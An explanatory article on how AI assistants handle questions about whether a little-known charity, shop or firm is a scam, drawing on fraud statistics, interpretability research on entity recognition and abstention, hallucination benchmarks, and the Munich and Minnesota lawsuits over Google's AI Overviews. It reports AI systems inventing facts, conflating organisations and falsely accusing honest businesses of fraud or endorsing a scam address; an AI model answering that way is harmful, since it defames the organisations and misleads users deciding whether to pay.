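# How AI assistants should answer when asked whether a little-known organisation is a scam

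## What is someone asking when they ask whether an organisation is a scam?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether a particular charity, shop, employer or investment firm is a scam, often shortly before paying it. An assistant has plenty of information about famous organisations but far less about an obscure entity, meaning a named organisation about which a model's training data and the open web hold little or no independent information.

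Take an invented example. Tarnmoor Relief Trust presents itself as a charity. Its website is eight months old and asks for a £200 donation by bank transfer. Someone who is inclined to give asks an assistant, "Is Tarnmoor Relief Trust a scam?", and the model behind the assistant has no memory of the name. Nothing in those facts settles whether Tarnmoor is honest. (In the real world a web search for the name turns up no exact match, only charities with similar names.)

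### What "scam" can mean

US federal agencies have no common definition of "scam", Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in *Consumer Protection* on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor. The GAO itself defines a scam as deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain. It has asked the agencies to agree on a definition, and the FBI has objected.

Britain has needed a more exact definition of a scam because refunds depend on it. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund customers who fall for an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which victims make the bank transfer themselves. The limit is £85,000 per scam, with conditions, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *APP fraud and other scams involving authorised payments or withdrawals*. The rules exclude civil disputes, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *Supporting the identification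 of APP scams and civil disputes* (2024) distinguishes from scams by whether there was intent to defraud. In an APP scam, someone uses dishonesty to get a consumer to transfer money, and either the money goes to someone the consumer didn't mean to pay or the payment isn't for the purpose the consumer had in mind.

In the plainest sense, a scam is criminal fraud. Tarnmoor would be a scam in this sense if its founders set it up to collect money and never meant to help anyone.

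Impersonation is different because the name belongs to a real organisation that has done nothing wrong. If Tarnmoor is an honest charity and a stranger has copied its website and changed the account number, "Is Tarnmoor a scam?" has no good one-word answer, because only the copy is fraudulent. In 2025, nearly one in three fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, concerned impostors.

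People also use "scam" to describe a legal business that behaves badly, such as one that makes pushy calls or sells subscriptions that are very hard to cancel. The FTC invites the public to report "fraud, scams, and bad business practices", which suggests it sees them as different things. An angry donor might call a charity a scam for spending most of its income on fundraising, even if it broke no law.

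Sometimes a buyer calls a shop a scam only because a purchase was disappointing, such as a shoddy coat that arrived three weeks late. Without evidence of intent to defraud, the Payment Systems Regulator would treat this as a probable civil dispute. It adds that even non-delivery does not prove a scam on its own.

These senses overlap. The regulator says scams and civil disputes "might look very similar". In one of its examples, a newly formed business advertises itself as long established. That is a lie, but if the business means to deliver and does, the customer's complaint probably belongs in the civil courts. Another example is a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. It is a scam, but it may have satisfied customers for a while. Official categories don't separate the senses clearly either. ONS, the UK's statistics office, defines fraud as deliberate deception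 but includes faulty goods in its description of "consumer and retail fraud", so the shoddy coat might or might not count as fraud.

An assistant that replies "yes" or "no" has picked one meaning of "scam" without telling the user which. The choice also changes what counts as evidence. Forty angry reviews about late delivery help a lot in deciding whether to buy a coat from a seller, but they are weak evidence of whether the seller is a criminal.

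### The decision behind the question

Most people who ask are probably deciding whether to pay, donate, apply for a job, or send a scan of their passport. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes a typical case. The writer's partner received an email warning that malware had infected her device, and the writer searched for the sender's address. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, called it a legitimate address for Google security alerts and advised taking appropriate action, which here would have meant installing the scammers' software. The writer instead contacted Google's press office, which confirmed that the address was not Google's. This is a single anecdote about an email address, but the writer was searching in order to decide what to do next, and the AI Overview gave bad advice as well as a wrong answer.

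The decision also depends on things other than the organisation's honesty, such as what the user would lose by walking away. Tarnmoor's would-be donor can wait a week, or give the £200 to a better-known charity with the same aims, and lose almost nothing. A job applicant who walks away from an honest employer may lose a salary, so the two could sensibly make opposite decisions even if they were equally unsure.

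Data on how often people ask are thin and come mostly from OpenAI, which has a product to promote. Its September 2025 newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, puts "scam checks" at around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month worldwide. It also cites a TrueDot poll of 1,034 US adults in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, though only 16% of older Americans had. A month later, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. The habit is clearly widespread, but the 15 million includes pasted text messages and screenshots as well as questions about named organisations. OpenAI does not give the split, so the share that resembles the Tarnmoor question is unknown.

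### How much people lose

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, across 3 million reports, up from a little over $12 billion in 2024, according to the FTC's March testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Investment scams made up about half of the 2025 total. Most victims never report, so the true total is very uncertain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for underreporting, it estimates that losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

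British fraud figures come from several sources. ONS estimates 4.5 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, up 11% on the year before, but its bulletin doesn't put a monetary value on them. The usual source for that is UK Finance, the banks' trade body, whose *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives £1.28 billion stolen in 2025 over 4.06 million cases. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) gives £879.8 million for investment fraud alone, compared with UK Finance's £221.5 million. The police count what victims report, while UK Finance counts what its members confirm, so adding the two figures would be a mistake.

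Much of this has little to do with the Tarnmoor question. Most British cases are thefts from cards and accounts, where the victim never chose to pay anyone, and banks usually refund the money. According to an earlier ONS release, around 3 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and victims got everything back in 2.1 million of them.

The relevant category here is what UK Finance calls "malicious payee" fraud, in which the payer sends money to the recipient they intended, for what they believe is a legitimate purpose, but the recipient is a fraud. Losses of this kind rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, about three quarters of the money that victims themselves transferred to fraudsters. Some of that rise reflects older scams that were discovered late, since people can take years to realise that an investment was fake. Banks also have weaker defences against this kind of fraud.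 Confirmation of payee, the check that an account belongs to the name the customer typed, helps when a criminal has diverted a payment. It would do little for Tarnmoor's donor, because a fraudulent Tarnmoor could hold an account in its own name. The donor still needs to judge whether the payee is legitimate, and people are now asking AI assistants to make that judgement.

### What the model has to go on

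A language model learns by predicting text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions improve, and whatever the model can later recall without looking anything up is its parametric memory. The model tends to retain facts repeated on thousands of pages but often not a fact from a single page, and it cannot recall anything that appeared after the developers gathered its training data. An eight-month-old website may well be too new to be in that data.

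Many assistants can also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or database entries and answering from them. This helps a lot when journalists, regulators or customers have written about the organisation. A search for Tarnmoor returns Tarnmoor's own website, which gives the assistant far more text but hardly any more independent evidence.

Five quite different things could lie behind the name.

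| Kind of obscure entity | What Tarnmoor would be | What the model recalls | What a first search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and small | Volunteers who have run local appeals for years and only lately built a website | Nothing | Its own website |
| Honest and new | A charity that its trustees founded eight months ago | Nothing | Its own website |
| Fraudulent and new | A website built to collect transfers | Nothing | Its own website, perhaps with planted reviews |
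| Clone of a real organisation | A copy of another charity's name, registration number or pages | Nothing, or facts about the original | The copy, the original, or both |
| Non-existent | A name that the user misheard or a chatbot made up | Nothing | Nothing, or pages about similar names |

Finding a live website makes the non-existent organisation unlikely, since somebody built the site. It does little to separate the rest.

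When a model recalls nothing about an organisation, that is evidence of fraud only if the model would be likely to recall something about an honest organisation of the same kind. Suppose it would recall nothing about 99 in 100 honest charities of Tarnmoor's size and age, and nothing about 99 in 100 fraudulent ones. Recalling nothing about Tarnmoor then leaves the odds of fraud unchanged, because it multiplies them by 0.99 divided by 0.99, which is one. Recalling nothing would be suspicious if Tarnmoor claimed to be a national charity that had operated for sixty years.

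A polished website is also a poor guide, because it is easy to make. According to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, criminals use AI-generated videos, fake websites and chatbots to appear legitimate. Reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 to 956 in a year. Those numbers are small beside the national totals, but victims cannot always tell when AI played a part. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT to produce a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and images of forged stock-purchase confirmations. An honest volunteer group, on the other hand, may have an ugly website and no reviews. A request for a bank transfer is ambiguous too. Bank payments account for the largest losses by value in the FTC's records, but many small charities ask for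 transfers because they are simple and cheap.

A clone creates a separate risk because the model may recall facts about the wrong organisation. Entity conflation is the mistake of attributing one organisation's facts to another, usually one with a similar name or trade. The model can then attribute the original's good record to a fraudulent copy, or a namesake's bad record to an honest charity.

Telling these cases apart usually requires a source of record, which is the official register, warning list or court file that holds the authoritative entry on a particular fact. Even that entry may prove less than it seems to. The Payment Systems Regulator tells banks that registration at Companies House, the UK's company register, may not be enough on its own to show that a firm trades legitimately.

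### Verdict, hedged answer or abstention

The assistant can respond to the Tarnmoor question in three ways. One is to give a verdict, a direct statement that Tarnmoor is or is not a scam. A wrong verdict is either a false accusation against an honest organisation or a false reassurance about a fraudulent one. False accusations drive donors and customers away from honest organisations, and some have ended in court. A user who is falsely reassured loses the £200, and AI tools have already endorsed fake firms. Banks can make the same two errors when deciding refund claims, and the Payment Systems Regulator warns them that a mistake can seriously affect both the consumer and the alleged scammer.

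A hedged answer gives a verdict or estimate with a degree of uncertainty, for instance "Tarnmoor is probably legitimate, but I'm not certain." How far a user can rely on that "probably" depends on the assistant's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant tells a hundred users that it is 80% sure their charity is honest, and about eighty of the charities are, it is well calibrated at that level. But calibration is measured across many answers, so an assistant could be perfectly calibrated by giving every obscure charity the same percentage, the share of them that are honest. That answer would tell a donor nothing about Tarnmoor in particular.

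Or the assistant can abstain and give no verdict. If it says only "I have no information about Tarnmoor Relief Trust", the answer is true but doesn't help the donor decide whether to pay. A more useful answer would also mention that the website is eight months old and that the search found nothing independent about the trust. The assistant can then suggest checking the charity register before sending the £200.

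## Can a model tell that it does not know an organisation?

An assistant can only admit that it has no information about Tarnmoor if the model internally distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Researchers have found signals that do this, mostly in tests on people, films, songs and places. But models often answer even when these signals mark a name as unfamiliar. The signals also measure only familiarity, which is very weak evidence of whether a small charity is honest.

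### From a name to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Relief" is probably one token and "Tarnmoor" probably several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the lists. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

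When a model reads a familiar name, early attention heads combine the pieces of the name at its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token and move them to the point where the answer begins. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) confirmed this pattern in two of Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*, then studied what changes when the name is unfamiliar. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

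"Do I Know This Entity?" uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on names the model knew, and others almost only on names it didn't. The same features worked for all four types of entity tested. In the smaller Gemma model, the best unknown-name feature was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film title "20 Angry Men".

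The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking 100 questions about unknown entities while "steering" the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature to its internal numbers as it runs. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost every time, and stopping the model from using that feature made it decline much less often. Boosting the known-name feature had a weaker effect overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist.

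Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it lacks information. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress that circuit, so the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

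### Why models answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that when a model invents an answer, it often contains information that it should abstain, but this does not stop it from answering. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definitive answer, passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing.

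Their measure is a margin, which they calculate just before the model produces its first word:

margin = (highest logit of any token that would start an answer) − (highest logit of any token that would start an abstention)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so its top answering token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstaining token (e^3.25). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained.

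Margins tended to be lower on unanswerable questions. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, and this share ranged from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP to find the components responsible. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, adding pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They classed components as promoting commitment if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The remaining gates followed the pressure. The resulting "commit-abstain circuit" contained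 a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The commitment components generally come earlier in the model than the abstention components. The push towards answering builds up until about 80% of the way through, even on questions that the model goes on to decline, and the abstention components are often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times cut wrong commitments by about a third, but the models then declined 41.5% of the answerable questions, up from 32.0%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate wrong commitments.

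Removing the commitment components also made the models answer more, which complicates this account. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues say this is because the same components carry much of the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the components can't be a simple "answer" switch.

The best evidence that models underuse their own signals comes from a small classifier that reads the circuit's activity. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, whereas a question about Tarnmoor has an answer that the model hasn't learned, so applying the result to unfamiliar names is an extrapolation.

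Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to the Tarnmoor case. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. Some of the names are of organisations, but the results don't report them separately. They calculated an "abstention direction" at each layer by averaging the model's internal numbers over 64 questions with invented names and subtracting the average over the 64 matching questions with real names.

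Adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. However, adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real things.

The direction also overlaps a little with the one for refusing harmful requests (cosine similarity 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The researchers asked Qwen who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. Qwen first failed to recall any such character, but after they subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, it named an actress who doesn't exist. This is only one example from a small model, but it suggests that making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests might also make it more likely to invent facts.

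### How often models invent

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 62,411 names and terms that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made these by recombining parts of real names and terms, producing ones such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model that describes one of them as real has made something up. They asked about each one in several ways, and another AI model judged whether the model had abstained in each response. The table gives the percentage of responses in which models did not abstain, for invented events, creative works and places.

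| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

Most of these models do much better when asked only whether the thing exists. The other questions presuppose that it exists, as does "Is Tarnmoor a scam?", though Jung and Gonen did not test questions about scams.

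Newer and larger models are not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash on all four questions, and Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters did worse than the 14-billion version. Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent partly because it abstains more in general. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on well-known ones.

A model can also make things up when it abstains. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false information about related things in 11 of them. When asked about a non-existent "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known and then gave the date and place of a different collision.

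*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on real entities, including businesses, drawn at random from Wikidata. Each model was asked to write a 200-word overview of each entity, including three specific facts, and to decline if it didn't know the entity well enough. An automated check first compared each answer with the entity's Wikipedia description to see whether it was about the right entity. If it was, a second check looked for the three facts.

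| Model | Declined to answer (%) | Answers that did not match the entity (%) | Facts wrong or missing when the entity matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 23.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

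The entity check agreed with human judges only about 78% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little, but larger ones are informative. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about five times as often as GPT-5 and was no more likely to describe the wrong entity when it did answer. Even the best models got roughly a quarter of the facts wrong or left them out after identifying the entity correctly. Someone asking about a charity could therefore get a correct description of its work with the wrong founding date or location.

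Both benchmarks offer some evidence on how rarity affects models' answers. Jung and Gonen compared invented names with real names that appeared at most 15 times in their document collection and with common names that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare names (0.777) but weakly with those on common names (0.306). The models also worded their abstentions similarly for invented and rare names. Although Robertson and colleagues don't report scores by rarity, they estimate each question's difficulty from the entity's popularity and the kind of facts requested, and harder questions got moderately lower scores (rank correlation −0.403).

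Neither benchmark provides much evidence about organisations as small as Tarnmoor. PhantomBench covers none, and KGHaluBench gives no separate score for businesses. Robertson and colleagues skipped any entity without popularity statistics, so even their obscure businesses are better documented than a new local charity. Newer models have replaced most of the models in both tables, so the best current assistants may do better.

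### Why a half-familiar name is worse

Anthropic found that the "can't answer" default sometimes fails when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The known-entity feature can still switch on and suppress the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer without any facts to support it. A completely strange name would have left the default in place, so Claude can be more likely to make up an answer about a name it slightly recognises.

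Organisations seem especially exposed to this because their names reuse the same words. Thousands of charities have "Relief" or "Trust" in their names, and those words suggest a description with a founding date, a cause and a region. Nobody in these studies checked whether a name like Tarnmoor Relief Trust triggers the known-entity features. The nearest evidence is Jung and Gonen's finding that models made up more about invented names when those names were more plausible as text or closer to a real name. This held in all seven models they analysed, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so plausibility explains a small part of the problem.

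But there is also some evidence that the model can detect an unknown name even when it closely resembles a famous one. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature still responded to "20 Angry Men", which is one word away from the title of a famous film.

Sometimes the model swaps in a similar name and answers about that without telling the user. This is one way entity conflation happens with organisations.

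### Is an unfamiliar organisation suspicious?

The earlier 99-in-100 example assumed that the model is as likely to lack information about an honest charity as about a fraudulent one. But new frauds might well be more obscure than honest charities, which could change the result.

Let *h* be the chance that the model fails to recognise an honest organisation of a given kind, and *f* the same chance for a fraudulent one. Failing to recognise the name multiplies the odds of fraud by *f*/*h*. Since *f* can't exceed 1, the multiplier can't exceed 1/*h*.

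Suppose that 5% of charities like Tarnmoor are fraudulent and that the model fails to recognise 90% of the honest ones. Even if the model never recognised a fraudulent one, failing to recognise Tarnmoor would multiply the odds of fraud by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. That would raise the probability from 5% to 5.5%, which shouldn't change anyone's decision. For an organisation that claims to be a large national charity, suppose instead that the model fails to recognise only 1% of honest charities of that size. The multiplier could then be as high as 100, which would raise the probability from 5% to 84%. These figures are invented, but a model's failure to recognise an organisation can be much stronger evidence of fraud when the organisation claims to be large.

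None of these studies measured *h* for small honest charities, but it is probably high, because models respond similarly to rare real names and invented ones. Tarnmoor would be even harder to recognise than most of the rare names. Jung and Gonen's document collection stops in 2023, so their filter would class an active eight-month-old charity as non-existent.

The model's failure to recognise Tarnmoor's name adds almost nothing once the assistant has considered the age of its website, which the donor can already see is eight months old. A better argument for suspicion is that fraudulent organisations tend to be new, and new organisations tend to be unfamiliar. That may be true, but it makes the unfamiliar name a sign of newness, so treating it as a second warning sign would count the same fact twice.

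Treating unfamiliar names as suspicious would also be predictably unfair. Robertson and colleagues note that Wikidata under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics. If training data has similar gaps, this rule would penalise a village association in Bangladesh more than an equally honest one in Surrey.

### Tarnmoor from memory alone

Suppose the donor asks about Tarnmoor and the assistant can't search. If the mechanism works, the name activates no known-entity features, so nothing overrides the model's tendency to abstain, and the assistant replies that it doesn't recognise the trust. It should add that not recognising a small or new charity is normal and is no sign of fraud.

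The assistant could go wrong in several ways. The words "Relief Trust" might be familiar enough that it invents a history of flood appeals and a founding date in 2009. That would falsely reassure the donor if Tarnmoor is a fraud, and the history would be untrue even if Tarnmoor is honest. Or the assistant might correctly say that it has no information and then call this a red flag, which pushes the donor towards a false accusation. It might also say that it doesn't know Tarnmoor and then add a false detail about a similarly named charity.

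Follow-up questions can lead a model to invent details. A donor who asks "What does Tarnmoor do?" or "Where is it based?" is asking as if the model knows the charity. In Jung and Gonen's tests, models usually invented more in answer to questions like these than when asked whether something exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on 31% of the "what is it?" questions about invented names. The donor may take a confident description as a sign that Tarnmoor is real, even though the model has received no new information since it said that it didn't recognise the name.

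## How do honest organisations come to be called scams?

An assistant that searches the web can still accuse an honest organisation, because it may mistake criticism of another organisation for criticism of this one. In the best-documented case, Google's AI Overview confused a German publisher with two other firms and told people that the publisher was known for dubious practices. A Munich court examined the accusations one by one in May 2026, so most of them can be traced to their source.

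### The publisher and the word "Betrugsmasche"

A Munich publisher with 12 brands sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", the German for a fraud scheme. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), the AI Overview began with "Yes" and included the claims that Verlagshaus24 was "known for dubious business practices" and that people often saw it as a scam.

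The official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the rest of the overview. Under a heading about the characteristics of the alleged scam, the overview listed subscription traps, debt collectors, paid digital content that never unlocked, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. It then advised readers to refuse unjustified demands, object by registered post, cancel any subscription in time, find a specialist lawyer and, only at the end, look at customer reviews. It closed by urging extreme caution because, it said, this was a known scheme.

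A second search on 26 January produced a different text with the same opening word. It described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as" another company with a similar name, and mentioned surprise bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that many people could not remember.

The publisher and a subsidiary that also appeared in the first overview submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that doesn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

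Getting the text corrected was slow. The companies' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the companies then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews began warning users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm of a similar name, so Google's system could tell the two apart at least some of the time.

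### How the accusation took shape

The court saw the overviews and the pages they cited, but not the workings of Google's system, so some of what follows is inference.

Google had helped to word the leading search. It didn't dispute that its autocomplete offered "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") when someone typed the shop's name. Autocomplete draws on what other people have searched for. If enough cautious customers check whether a shop is a scam, the word may appear as a suggestion, and customers who had no suspicions may then click on it. The suggestion is evidence that people have asked whether the shop is a scam, which is much weaker than evidence that it is one.

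Adding "scam" to a search also changes which pages come back. A search engine looks for pages that match the whole query, so a page that uses the word "scam" about a similarly named organisation can outrank a page about the right one that doesn't. The risk is higher for a little-known organisation, because there may be no page that contains both its name and the word "scam". If a donor searches for "Tarnmoor Relief Trust scam", the closest match might be a news report about another charity with "Relief" in its name.

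Even when every page is about the right organisation, searching for "scam" gives a skewed sample. Suppose 40 of a shop's 2,000 online reviews call it a scam, and the assistant reads the ten that best match that word. All ten will be damning. They would look the same if the shop had 40 such complaints among only 100 reviews, so the assistant cannot tell from them whether 2% or 40% of reviewers felt cheated.

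Entity conflation, or treating two organisations as one, came next. A model that answers from retrieval combines extracts from several pages into one text. Each extract may be accurate about its own subject, but nothing in the process guarantees that they are all about the same company. In the second Munich overview, most of the harm came from the words "also known as", which equated the publisher with another company. The model could then attribute every complaint about that company to the publisher.

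The first overview also accused the publisher of operating under several names to make itself harder to identify. Some of the names it gave belonged to the publisher's own group, which has 12 brands and so naturally trades under several names. The others belonged to the unconnected firms and looked like aliases only because the model had merged the companies.

Finally, the answer followed the format of a consumer warning, listing signs of the scam and then advice on what to do. This probably made matters worse, since a heading such as "typical scams" has to be followed by a list, and ordinary complaints can fill it. The publisher did have unhappy customers, and Google turned up reviews and forum posts about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified reminders and unfriendly service. On their own, these complaints suggest a company that may be bad at handling subscriptions, but they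 read like parts of a fraud when listed beside another firm's invented phone calls.

The table sets out where the main accusations came from and whether the court ordered Google to stop making them.

| Accusation in the overviews | What lay behind it | Did the court prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected with two other firms | No linked page made the connection | Yes |
| Sends bills after phone calls that never took place | A law firm's article that does not mention the publisher | Yes |
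| Lures customers into subscriptions without their knowledge | Reviews about poor service, none about unwitting sign-ups | Yes |
| Keeps paid digital content locked and ignores letters | At most, reviews by unknown users that nobody had checked | Yes |
| Works with a debt collection agency | Neither side proved or disproved it | No |

The result in the last row depended on the burden of proof. Where an accusation could seriously damage the companies' reputation, the court required Google to prove it, and Google could not. The court didn't consider the claim that they worked with a debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden, so the companies had to disprove it and had not done so. In parts of the judgment, "untrue" therefore means only that Google couldn't prove the accusation. For example, the court treated the accusation that the publisher doesn't answer its post as untrue because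 Google had only anonymous reviews to support it, and did not investigate whether the publisher answers.

### Whose words were they?

German courts have usually been lenient with search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine need not check the pages it lists and must act only once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The court had ruled similarly on autocomplete in 2013, holding that a provider becomes responsible once it knows about the problem. Google argued that an AI Overview should be treated the same way because it only displays other people's information.

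The Munich court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. It pointed to the opening "Yes", the wording, the headings and the advice, none of which came from the linked pages. But it gave most weight to accusations that appeared in no source. The publisher could not sue the law firm over the "Premium Gold Packages", because the law firm had never accused it of selling them. If Google weren't responsible either, the publisher would have had nobody to sue.

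The court also thought that Google could feasibly compare its overview with the pages behind it, even though a search engine cannot easily find out whether those pages are true. The comparison would have been simple in this case, because the first article cited did not contain the publisher's name. The judges left open whether Google must make such a check before anyone complains, but here the companies had complained twice and Google still hadn't made it.

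Google's other main argument was that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court answered with a rule from press law. A newspaper is liable for a front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. An AI Overview also makes sense on its own, and these gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

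Some evidence suggests that the links would not have been much of a safeguard anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis of AI Overviews by Oumi, an AI start-up, for the *New York Times*. With Google's Gemini 3 model, 91% of answers were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of those correct answers. Users therefore can't conclude that a claim is false just because the linked page doesn't support it. Google has since moved on to newer models, and these figures are not specific to questions about scams.

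It is less clear how the court would have treated a prominent warning. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google also relied on the label that marks an overview as AI-generated, but the judgment records only the argument about links and what users generally know. The judges stressed that the text itself contained no hint of unreliability, so a clear caution next to the accusation might have helped Google.

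Vague wording did not help Google, however. The first overview used the word "alleged" in a heading, and the second referred only to "indications" of scams. The injunction covers both and expressly forbids Google to assert that there are indications of fraud. An assistant that replaces "Tarnmoor is a scam" with "there are signs that Tarnmoor may be a scam" has softened the accusation, but the signs must still exist and be about Tarnmoor.

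The court rejected Google's appeal to freedom of expression on the same reasoning. It accepted that "known for dubious business practices" was an opinion, and German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one rested mainly on a connection that did not exist. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

### Google's defence and the appeal

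Google also pointed to the negative reviews and said that the companies had not shown why the statements were untrue. It added that the disputed text had disappeared after a machine-learning revision, so there was no longer any risk of repetition. The court did not accept that the risk had passed, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the text again. Repetition is hard to rule out because, as a Berlin court explained in a separate judgment, the system writes a new text for every search, so its answers are not reliably repeatable.

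Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction and must pay 80% of the costs. The injunction is a preliminary order from a court of first instance. Google told reporters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) also reported in June that the ruling was not final. There appears to have been no appeal decision by early December.

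The case is narrow in that it concerned two companies and a handful of searches, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But none of the causes was peculiar to this publisher. Many organisations have a name similar to that of one with a bad reputation, and people can search for any of them with the word "scam".

### Wolf River Electric

A lawsuit in Minnesota describes a very similar error, though its claims are still allegations. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor that Justin Nielsen and three friends founded in 2014, is suing Google in a state court in Ramsey County (*Summons*, 2025). The company alleges that Google's AI falsely told users that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company.

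Google's text cited numerous sources, but the complaint says that none of them reported an attorney general's lawsuit against Wolf River or found it guilty of the other misconduct described, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Four of the company's officers are also suing because some overviews named them. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company alleges the AI conflated Wolf River with other companies that faced unrelated legal actions.

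In this case too, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "lawsuit", "lawsuit reddit" and "lawsuit update Minnesota" when people typed the company's name. It isn't clear whether these suggestions appeared before or after the false statements. People who read about a lawsuit in an AI Overview may well search for it, which could make the suggestions more prominent and lead more people to the same overview.

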